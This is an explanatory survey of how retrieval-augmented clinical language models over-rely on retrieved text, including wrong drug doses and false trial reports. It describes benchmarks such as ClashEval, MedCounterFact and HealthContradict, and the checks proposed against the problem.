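# Over-reliance on retrieved text in clinical language models, and the checks proposed against it

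## How clinical models use retrieved text, and what over-reliance means

A clinical language model is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary prose, such as what to prescribe for a patient whose history a doctor has typed in. Many such systems first search a collection of medical text (guidelines, drug references, research papers, patient records) and pass what they find to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. This gives the model information it would otherwise lack, but it can also cause new errors, because the retrieved text may be wrong or have little to do with the patient. Over-reliance is a model's tendency to follow retrieved text more closely than its accuracy and relevance justify.

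Many clinicians already query retrieval-based tools. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, one such platform, had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management.

### From question to answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. To answer a question, the model predicts one piece, appends it, and predicts the next from all the text so far, continuing until the answer is complete. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone. Any other information must be in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to answer.

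RAG fills part of the prompt automatically. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care*, divide the work into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens in advance. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an encoder, which is a separate model, turns each chunk into a vector: a long list of numbers, arranged so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search program compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $d$ of each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

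$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The program ranks the chunks by this score and pastes the top few, called the retrieved context, into the prompt with the question. The model generates its answer from the whole prompt.

Older search methods count shared words instead. A keyword search for "heart attack" will miss a passage that uses only "myocardial infarction", which a vector search should find. Some newer systems let the model run several searches in turn and determine when it has retrieved enough text, but a single search per question is still common in medicine.

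*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 35 published medical systems and built a typical one. Its collection held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, plus 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work, Wikipedia, and 723,000 passages from the guidelines of nine organisations. MedCPT, a retriever trained on PubMed search logs, searched this collection, and the model received the 16 highest-ranked passages.

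Similarity is an imperfect proxy for usefulness. A medical answer often depends on a fact that does not resemble the question, such as the finding that separates one diagnosis from another. As Kim and colleagues point out, a search that ranks by similarity can therefore return text on the right topic that lacks the evidence the answer needs. A system that always takes the top 16 passages will take 16 even if only two in the collection are useful, so some designers add a minimum score.

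### What a clinical system retrieves, and why

Guidelines and research papers, the most familiar source, describe what tends to work for a class of patients. Drug references are narrower and list doses, contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take the drug) and interactions with other drugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a system could retrieve text from them while pharmacy staff enter a prescription, when errors in dose or frequency can occur.

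The patient's own chart is a different kind of source, because it holds facts about one person and hardly any general medicine. At a growing number of hospitals, clinicians can question a model built into the record system. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) drew on the charts of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care; the median patient had 400 notes and one had 9,319. Charts of that length often exceed what a model can take in at once, so the model has to work from a selection. Clinicians also copy text from one note to the next, so an old statement can appear many times, and a single note may mix today's findings with those of an earlier visit. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising such records, argues that a set of relevant fragments may not amount to a complete clinical picture, and that a model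 given a partial record may still produce a coherent answer.

Similar-patient retrieval finds past patients who resemble the current one and shows the model what their doctors prescribed. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, write this as $\hat{T}=M(P,C)$, with $C=\text{Retrieve}(P,D)$, where $P$ is the current patient's record, $D$ the store of past cases, $C$ the few cases most similar to $P$, $M$ the language model and $\hat{T}$ its ranked list of treatments. Their sample prompt describes a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and back pain. It includes two past cases that each end by recommending acetaminophen, 650 mg every six hours as needed, and the sample output repeats that recommendation word for word. The recommendation may be sensible for this patient, but the output doesn't show whether the model based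 it on his record or copied it from the other two cases. Garza and colleagues want the retrieved cases to be diverse so that the system does not repeat a single pattern of treatment.

Guidelines and past cases have opposite weaknesses. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), who present the drug-recommendation method *PACE-RAG*, call guideline retrieval too generic for patients with complicated conditions. Records of similar patients are more specific, but they can lead a model to recommend whatever most of those patients took, a problem called majority bias.

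Clinical models use retrieved text mainly because medical knowledge keeps changing after their training ends. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a new COVID-19 variant. A model trained before the variant appeared cannot describe it, but a search can fetch recent articles and add them to the prompt. The same is true of a newly approved drug or a revised guideline. Retrieval can also supply facts that were never in the training data, such as a hospital's local protocol or a particular patient's allergies.

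Retrieval also gives the reader a source to check. Without it, models sometimes produce references that do not exist, while a retrieved passage at least comes from a real document. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small model on the device itself. Such a model stores little specialist detail in its parameters, so it depends on the guidelines it retrieves, and each claim in its answers carries a citation that the user can look up. The citation does not itself verify the claim, however, and Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which parts of an answer came from which passage without human inspection.

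### Over-reliance and its opposite

Over-reliance means giving retrieved text more weight than its accuracy and its relevance to the patient justify. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a model that follows erroneous text when it has no firm answer of its own. Such a model may have had no way to detect the error, but under the wider definition it has still over-relied, and a resulting wrong dose is just as harmful to the patient. Clinicians can also over-rely on automated recommendations by accepting them without enough scrutiny, which is a separate problem but makes over-reliance by the model more dangerous.

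A model can also make the opposite error and ignore good evidence. For example, it might receive a new safety warning about a drug and still recommend the drug because its training data predate the warning. Researchers count the two errors separately, as context bias (the model gives the text's wrong answer although its own unaided answer was right) and prior bias (the model keeps its own wrong answer although the text is right). Reducing context bias can increase prior bias. A model that ignored all retrieved text would never over-rely on it, but would also gain nothing from retrieval.

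A fair test of over-reliance needs both correct and incorrect text. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a condition in which the supplied context is correct, so a model that discounts all context scores lower. *CLEAR* (2026), which is about weighing evidence from several sources in medicine, argues that a model should not trust whatever a search returns just because it needs outside knowledge.

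### Why this is not hallucination

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that "hallucination", commonly used for any false statement from a language model, should refer only to output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. They treat factuality, meaning whether the output is true of the world, as a separate matter. In one of their examples, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" has given the true location but has hallucinated, because its answer contradicts the document.

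Not everyone accepts the narrower meaning of "hallucination", and some widely cited surveys also count factual errors. With retrieved text, however, it is useful to separate faithfulness from correctness. A claim $c$ in an answer is faithful if the retrieved passage $R$ supports it, and correct if it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines a correct answer with an extra detail that is true but absent from the reference text. A faithfulness check marks that detail as an error, but a factual check does not. Over-reliance typically produces the reverse, a false claim that the model has reported accurately from the source.

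A copied error is therefore faithful to its source, and under Bang and colleagues' definition it is not a hallucination. A reader who follows the citation will find the same sentence there and may be reassured. Even a true sentence can do harm when the model takes it out of context. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can be accurate line by line and still leave a patient with a belief that the original document would have corrected.

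### One prescribing request, followed through

The patient and passages in this example are invented. A doctor types, "Woman, 68, osteoarthritis of the knee, chronic kidney disease, stomach ulcer four years ago. What should she take for the pain?" The system encodes the question, searches a mixed collection, and adds the four closest passages to the prompt. Each passage can make the answer worse in a different way.

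The top result is a drug-reference entry for paracetamol (acetaminophen). The drug is suitable and the entry answers the question, but a misprint gives the maximum daily dose for adults as 8 grams instead of 4. The model recommends paracetamol "up to 8 grams a day" and cites the entry. The error was already in the collection; the search found a relevant entry, and the model repeated it faithfully.

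The next passage is about recovery from knee replacement. It scores well because it shares many words with the request (knee, osteoarthritis, pain), and everything in it is true. It also mentions a short course of oxycodone, an opioid, after the operation. This woman has had no operation, so if oxycodone appears in her answer, the model has used irrelevant text that the search supplied.

The third passage reports a trial in which patients on celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, had few stomach ulcers. The model recommends naproxen, another anti-inflammatory, and cites the trial as evidence that naproxen is gentle on the stomach. The trial's finding is sound, but it is about celecoxib. This entity-attribution failure is hard to classify as either over-reliance or hallucination, because the model took a finding from the source but applied it to the wrong drug. A strict comparison of the answer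 with the passage would detect the error, while a loose one that matched only the wording about ulcers could miss it.

The last items are the records of three women in their sixties with painful knees. Their doctors gave them ibuprofen, and all three did well. The records are accurate, but none of these women had kidney disease or a past ulcer. Ibuprofen can make both worse, so it is a poor choice for the woman in the request, however many similar patients took it safely.

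### Where a check can sit

A verification stage is a separate step that checks retrieved text, a draft answer or a draft prescription before anyone uses it. Huh and colleagues argue that this stage is essential because language models are prone to over-reliance on retrieved text. Its position in the pipeline determines what information it has, and therefore which of the four faults it can catch.

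A check that runs before the model answers works from the request and the retrieved passages. It can remove the passage on knee replacement, or label the trial report as evidence about celecoxib only. It will probably keep the misprinted entry, which is relevant by any ordinary test. It can also remove a passage the model needed, so that the model relies too little on retrieved text.

Once the model has drafted an answer, the system can split it into single claims and compare each with its source, or ask the model to criticise its own work. Comparing the draft with the trial report should flag the sentence about naproxen. It will miss the incorrect figure of 8 grams, because that figure is in the source. Catching that error requires a second source or relevant knowledge built into the check.

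The last place for a check is between the draft prescription and the order that reaches the pharmacy. At that point the text has been reduced to a drug, a dose and a patient. Huh and colleagues place their check here. Their model drafts a prescription from the patient's history before seeing any similar cases, and a later step decides what to keep, add or remove. Software can also compare the dose with a stored maximum and the drug with the patient's listed conditions, or a pharmacist can do the same. Either would stop 8 grams of paracetamol, and could also stop the ibuprofen if the kidney disease is in the record.

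## Why a model follows the text it is given

Retrieved text affects an answer by changing how likely the model is to generate each possible next piece of text. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the retrieved context and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer generated so far. Retrieval changes the distribution from which the model draws the next piece, $y_t$, from $p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ to $p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})$. The standard procedure has no separate step that estimates whether $c$ is true. How much $c$ changes the answer depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and the retrieved text itself.

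### How much weight a source deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a benchmark for how far the answer should move. Suppose a drug's maximum daily dose must be 10, 20, 30 or 40 mg. Before retrieval, a model gives 20 mg a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. A retrieved reference then states 40 mg. If the reference is right with probability $r$, and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong doses, the odds of 40 mg should rise by a factor of

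$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

If a reference is right 90% of the time, the factor is 27. The odds of 40 mg rise from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, and the model should change its answer. If the reference is right 60% of the time, the factor is 4.5. The probability of 40 mg rises to only 33%, and 20 mg remains the better answer at 52%. The model's initial confidence also matters. If it had started with 97% on 20 mg and 1% on each other dose, even the 90% reference would have raised 40 mg to only 21%. A reference that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random pick among the four doses, so the model should give it no weight.

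*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared Qwen and Gemma with this formula by telling them how accurate the source of a suggested answer was. Both moved towards the suggestion even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the small model SmolLM3-3B behaved as if every suggestion were fully credible, while GPT-4o mini erred in the opposite direction and tended to keep its answer even when the suggestion was correct.

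The formula assumes that when a source is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, which is seldom true of real errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that without this assumption, a source's reliability is not enough to determine how much weight it should get. It also finds that a suggestion persuades a model more when the model already gives that answer some support, so a source that repeats one of the model's typical mistakes is especially likely to mislead it. In medicine, this could happen with an outdated dose if the same old web page was in both the model's training data and the collection it searches.

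### Training and prompts that favour the supplied text

Early language models often ignored what was in front of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA, a model from Meta, a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference:

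$$\tilde p(y_t)\propto p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and larger values give the document more influence. Suppose the only possible doses are 20 mg and 45 mg, and a document raises the probability of 45 mg from 10% to 60%. With $\alpha=1$, the weight of 45 mg is $0.6\times(0.6/0.1)=3.6$ and that of 20 mg is $0.4\times(0.4/0.9)\approx0.18$, so the probability of 45 mg rises to 95%. This helps if the document is right, but if 45 mg is a misprint, the method has raised the probability of the error from 60% to 95%, because the formula has no term for the document's reliability.

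Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap, a set of questions in which the right answer in each document has been replaced with a random one. The test counts the replacement as correct, so a model scores higher by repeating what a clinician would consider an error. LLaMA-30B scored 9.6% with normal decoding and 37.7% with the context-aware method. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, scored 73.0% without it. The comparison is imperfect because FLAN-T5's training had included the original questions behind NQ-Swap, but it suggests that instruction training can greatly increase reliance on the supplied text. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) tries to prevent the decoding method from making answers worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another version of it.

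Training can also build the preference into a model. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, created 10,000 short questions with passages, some of which contradicted known facts. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded answers that matched the passage even when it was false. The full method raised the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 22.6% across 11 tasks. In early trials that rewarded only short answers, models tended to copy parts of the passage and lost the ability to write longer responses.

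*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) observes that such training has mainly rewarded answers that are correct according to the given context, and proposes also rewarding a model for declining to answer when the context is insufficient. This would help when a passage omits the dose, but not when it states the wrong one.

It is harder to establish how far commercial training has the same effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tracked model preferences through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On most of its test material, the finished model preferred summaries faithful to their source more strongly than the raw model had, although safety training weakened this preference. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* reports that a simple reward for following hints can teach a model to respond to a source that carries no information.

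The prompt often includes an instruction to follow the text. The default instruction in LlamaIndex, a software library for building retrieval systems, is "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query," as shown in its *Completion Prompts Customization*. When the only document was an essay by the programmer Paul Graham, a system using this prompt answered "Who is Joe Biden?" by saying that the provided information had no details about him. After the developers changed the prompt to allow the model's own knowledge, the system produced a short biography. The default sensibly discourages answers that no document supports, but a model that follows it will repeat a misprinted dose even if its parametric knowledge includes the right one. The default instructions for chat models also forbid direct references to the context, so a reader may not learn that the dose came from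 a retrieved page.

### How copying works inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the computations that produce a model's output. Much of their work on copying concerns attention heads, small components that pick out earlier pieces of the text and carry information forward from them. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) traces the explanation to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. If a drug reference contains "maximum daily dose 8 grams" and the draft answer has reached "maximum daily dose", an induction head makes "8" more likely, and it can do this without any information about safe doses.

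*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a way to find attention heads that copy from long documents. Researchers hide an answer among irrelevant passages and measure what fraction of it each head copies into the output. *HeadMem* (2026) used a related method to pick 16 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama model, and disabling them cut the model's score on a long-document test from 82.5 to 54.4. In a Qwen model, disabling 16 selected heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, while disabling random sets of heads lowered it to a median of 64.2. The selected heads matched words in the question to words in the document and missed evidence that shared no words with the question. A model may therefore favor a passage worded like the question, whether or not the passage is true.

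Disabling these heads is unlikely to work well, because the model also needs them to use correct text. Heads also don't keep fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites experiments in which heads that had favoured the context switched to favouring memory, or the reverse, after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) separates copying into selecting a source and transferring its content. An error in selection could put an accurately copied figure in the wrong place.

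Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that it is easier to make a model copy from its context than to make it stop. They gave three small models passages that made a false claim about the subject of a question, and other passages that mentioned the same false answer in an irrelevant sentence. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of passage as a vector $v$, and added a multiple of it to the internal state $h$, making $h+\alpha v$, to push a model towards copying or away from it. Setting $\alpha=-3$ could induce copying wherever in the prompt they applied it. Restoring the answer the model had learned in training took $\alpha=+30$, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the output less fluent. On one question set, it restored the right answer in at most 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B and 25% for the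 smaller OLMo model. The researchers had instructed the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it appeared there, which may have contributed to this imbalance. The models had only one or two billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger ones that hospitals use.

Citations may depend on similar matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined when Llama-3.1-8B adds a reference marker to an answer. The researchers ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the runs to see which parts changed the probability of a citation. When the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document stated that it is Kampala, the word "Uganda" was critical because it appeared in both. Changing the activity at that word in the question was enough to restore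 or remove the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers expected.

A model could therefore recall an answer from training and attach a citation because the document names the same thing. The citation might be correct and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. How often this happens is unknown, because Van Dort and Heuss studied only one model, used simple factual questions, and did not trace how the model produced the answers themselves.

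### ClashEval: wrong documents against right answers

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often six models of the time followed a document that contradicted their own answer. The test has 1,294 questions in six subjects. Of these, 249 ask for drug doses and come from UpToDate, a reference website that many clinicians use. The researchers first recorded the model's unaided answer, $r(q)$. They then supplied a document $c$ and recorded the new answer, $r(q\mid c)$. Some documents were accurate. In others the researchers had multiplied the true dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10. They define the two kinds of error as

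$$\text{context bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)\text{ wrong}\;\mid\; c\text{ wrong},\ r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

$$\text{prior bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)\text{ wrong}\;\mid\; c\text{ right},\ r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

Read literally, these formulas also count wrong answers that match neither the document nor the model's unaided answer. The published rates exclude such answers, and so do the two bias columns below. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct when either the document or the unaided answer was right, but not both.

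| Model | Context bias | Prior bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Elsewhere Wu and colleagues give Claude Opus a context bias of 15.7%, which is half of 31.3%, and the same halving appears for all six models. The 31.3% figure is a share of the cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, as the formula requires. The halving fits a denominator that also includes an equal number of cases in which only the document was right. The 31.3% figure is therefore the one to use for how often a wrong document overturned a right answer.

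All six models repeated the document's errors far more often than they kept their own. An accurate document still raised GPT-4o's score on the drug questions from 57.8% to 86.3%. Adding four more documents on similar subjects made GPT-4o less likely to copy an error, with its context bias falling from 58.2% to 38.3% in that experiment. The extra documents also lowered GPT-4o's score on drug questions with a correct document to 81.9%, and Claude Opus's from 82.7% to 71.9%.

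One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg unaided. When the document gave the correct figure, the model answered 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, one and a half times the maximum. When the document gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, and it did not adopt 3 mg or 12 mg either. The 45 mg document turned an answer that was too low into one that was too high, but this error does not count towards context bias because the formula covers only cases in which the unaided answer was right.

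As in this example, models across the whole test adopted a document's figure less often the further it was from their own answer. Models with lower confidence adopted the document's answer more often. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that a model had given to each piece of its unaided answer. In the subject with the strongest effect, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence was associated with a 4.5-point fall in how often models followed the document.

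Both patterns are in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. Before reading the document, the model assigns some probability to a dose of 45 mg, which is close to the expected range, and almost none to 300 mg. This gives some protection against a misplaced decimal point, but little against an error of 50%, which a busy prescriber may also miss.

Wu and colleagues used the confidence pattern to build a simple check. Token-probability correction generates one answer with the document and one without it, then keeps the one with the higher average probability. Answers given with a document nearly always score high, so a calibrated version compares each score's percentile among answers of the same kind. On the pooled denominator, the calibrated version reduced GPT-4o's context bias from 30.4% to 10.7% and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, while prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Randomly replacing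 answers with answers generated without the document, until prior bias reached the same level, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the probabilities carry useful information.

That trade looks good partly because each source was right in half of the test's conflicts. The correction reduced context bias by about 20 points and increased prior bias by about 6. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if the document were right in more than three-quarters of conflicts, which is likely for a well-maintained drug reference. A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answers about doses are right. GPT-4o's unaided answers to the drug questions had an average probability of 82%, but only 58% of them were right. For Llama-3, the figures were 79% and 32%. The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

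### Newer models and the effect of the task

More recent models still readily follow false text when nothing tells them otherwise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single sentence containing a false answer before each of 450 general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates do not show that context bias has worsened since ClashEval, because they include questions that the models could not answer unaided, and most of the questions concerned films, books and similar works.

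The models followed the supplied text less often when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5's rate then fell to 84.0% overall, ranging from 94.6% on obscure facts to 71.0% on well-known ones. Telling it in a single message that it had previously given a certain answer had almost no effect. Asking a model for its own answer before showing it any documents might therefore reduce over-reliance, though mainly for facts it has learned well.

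Instructions had a larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, the rate of false answers dropped to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-4, which followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement. Neither result shows that the instruction is safe for prescribing. Jeripity Venkata's documents were always false, so the experiment could not measure how often the same wording leads a model to reject a correct safety warning.

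In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that how much a model should rely on a passage depends on the task, because some tasks call for the passage and others for the model's own knowledge. They first identified what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. The contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence out of the passage. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. The plausible error lowered the score most, as with olanzapine.

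GPT-5.2 did much worse in Sun and colleagues' test than GPT-5.5 did under Jeripity Venkata's similar instruction. Sun and colleagues used full passages instead of a single sentence, which may have made the contradictions more convincing. Their plausible passages also came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a low score means the model abandoned its own view, which is not always a mistake. Neither study used medical questions, though the MedCounterFact and HealthContradict tests do.

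In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models also relied more on a passage when it came with an explanation or was repeated. Adding a rationale to a contradicting passage improved performance when the model was supposed to follow the passage and worsened it when it was not. Compared with adding a rationale, repeating the passage helped at least as much on tasks that depended on it and distracted the model less on other tasks. When the model still made errors, it tended to choose whichever answer appeared most often. Hospital charts contain many copied notes, so this problem is likely to arise there.

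Models may also resist retrieved text when retrieval is most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the more changeable a fact is, the less a contradicting passage changes a model's answer, and that changeability predicts this resistance better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata, testing facts that rarely change, found that popularity mattered and a measure of changeability had no effect. If the first finding holds in medicine, a model might accept a misprint of a dose that rarely changes, yet keep repeating an old recommendation when the retrieved text contains the new guideline.

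The same conflict affects models that grade other models' answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched a reference answer, and compared its verdicts with human graders' on 50 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders was 0.79, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. In one case, a passage claimed that toothache could be treated at home and recommended motor oil. The answer repeated the passage, and its main point matched the reference answer, "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader that does this would catch some harmful copying, but it would not reliably measure faithfulness.

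## When the retrieved medical text is wrong or contradictory

In ClashEval's drug questions, a false document differed from the true one only in the dose. Medical text can be wrong in bigger ways. A web page may promote a treatment that does not work, two trials may reach opposite results, or a hospital note may contain advice that no sensible doctor would give. Several research groups have planted or collected errors like these and measured how often models repeat them.

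### Trial reports with the treatment replaced

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MedCounterFact from 203 real questions from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes expert reviews of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with the trial reports on which the experts based their verdict, about two per question. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to write four versions of each question and its reports, changing only the name of the treatment. The replacements were a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real medical treatment that usually did not fit the condition, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, and a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. The model refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 items.

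Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and several Llama models, answered "Higher", "Lower", "No Difference" or "Uncertain". The main score, evidence adherence, is the share of answers that match Cochrane's verdict on the original treatment. On an altered item, a match means the model analysed the bowling ball as though it were a real treatment. Scores are well below 100% because the task is hard even with genuine reports. In a supplementary analysis that excluded models that had to read long inputs in stages, adherence was between 40% and 60%.

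Without the trial reports, the models chose "Uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the originals, so they had some ability to recognise an implausible treatment. With the reports, they answered "Uncertain" less often, adherence rose, and their answers about heroin or a SIM card were much like those about the original drug. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model was about as insensitive to the substitutions as the smallest models, and a model with extra medical training did no better.

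Some of this acceptance is reasonable. "Blirbex" could be a drug approved after the model's training ended, and doctors sometimes find new uses for old drugs. Acceptance of the objects and poisons is more revealing, but even there an adherent answer does not always endorse the treatment. Cochrane's verdict was "No Difference" for 46.3% of the original questions, so many of the adherent answers about poisons said only that the poison did no better or worse than its comparator.

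The models' written reasoning rarely showed that they had noticed the problem. Mo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the reasoning by whether it recognised the treatment as implausible, and its labels agreed with human ones in 90% of a sample of 70. Explicit recognition was uncommon even without the trial reports, and adding them nearly eliminated it. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs showed no awareness. Given a trial report about HIV treatment, one model set out to subtract the percentage in the "standard" group from the percentage in the "ladder" group. Another accounted for a SIM card by calling it a "flat, possibly absorbable" material. A third, given cocaine as part of an HIV regimen, did question whether the article was valid.

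The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from objects using the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They then applied it at each mention of "toaster" in a false trial report. After about six mentions, the activity consistently resembled that for a treatment. Scattering the word through unrelated sentences from trial reports did not have this effect, so medical vocabulary alone does not explain it. This test covered only one word in one model, but it suggests that a long, coherent false report can affect a model more than a stray false sentence.

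Sceptical prompting, the easiest remedy to apply, did little to help models separate good evidence from bad. The prompt instructed models to question the plausibility of each claim and to prefer "Uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible. "Uncertain" answers became more common, but under this prompt, replacing a real treatment with a false one raised each model's "Uncertain" rate by less than 13 percentage points on average. Much of the increase in "Uncertain" answers was therefore for genuine trials too.

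Mo and colleagues tried two other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, a second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the tested model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer along with the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the false evidence. The second remedy resembles the condition in Jeripity Venkata's experiment where reminding a model of its earlier answer within a single message had almost no effect.

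### Documents that contradict each other

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with real web pages, some of which give bad health advice. Such pages are a more realistic hazard than absurd, made-up trials. The test has 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web documents in which one answers yes and the other no. Experts judged each document's stance and established the right answer from scientific evidence. The documents average 2,347 words, far longer than the single false sentences used in many other tests.

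Each model answered with no document, with only the correct one, with only the incorrect one, and with both in either order. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Correct first | Incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
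| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The right answer is "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would score higher than every model given only the incorrect document. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.5%, which means that false documents overturned at least one in six of its right answers. That is well below its context bias in ClashEval, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A model has more information to work from when it answers a yes-or-no question about a common health belief than when it gives the maximum dose of a particular drug.

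GPT-4o was 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct document came first. GPT-4.1 mini also did better with that order, but by a smaller margin. Order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B, and one very small biomedical model did better when the correct document came last. Search programs rank documents by similarity, not by whether they are correct, so a model that is sensitive to order may answer correctly or not depending on chance differences in wording. Sorting the documents by reliability might help GPT-4o, but the best order would have to be tested for each model.

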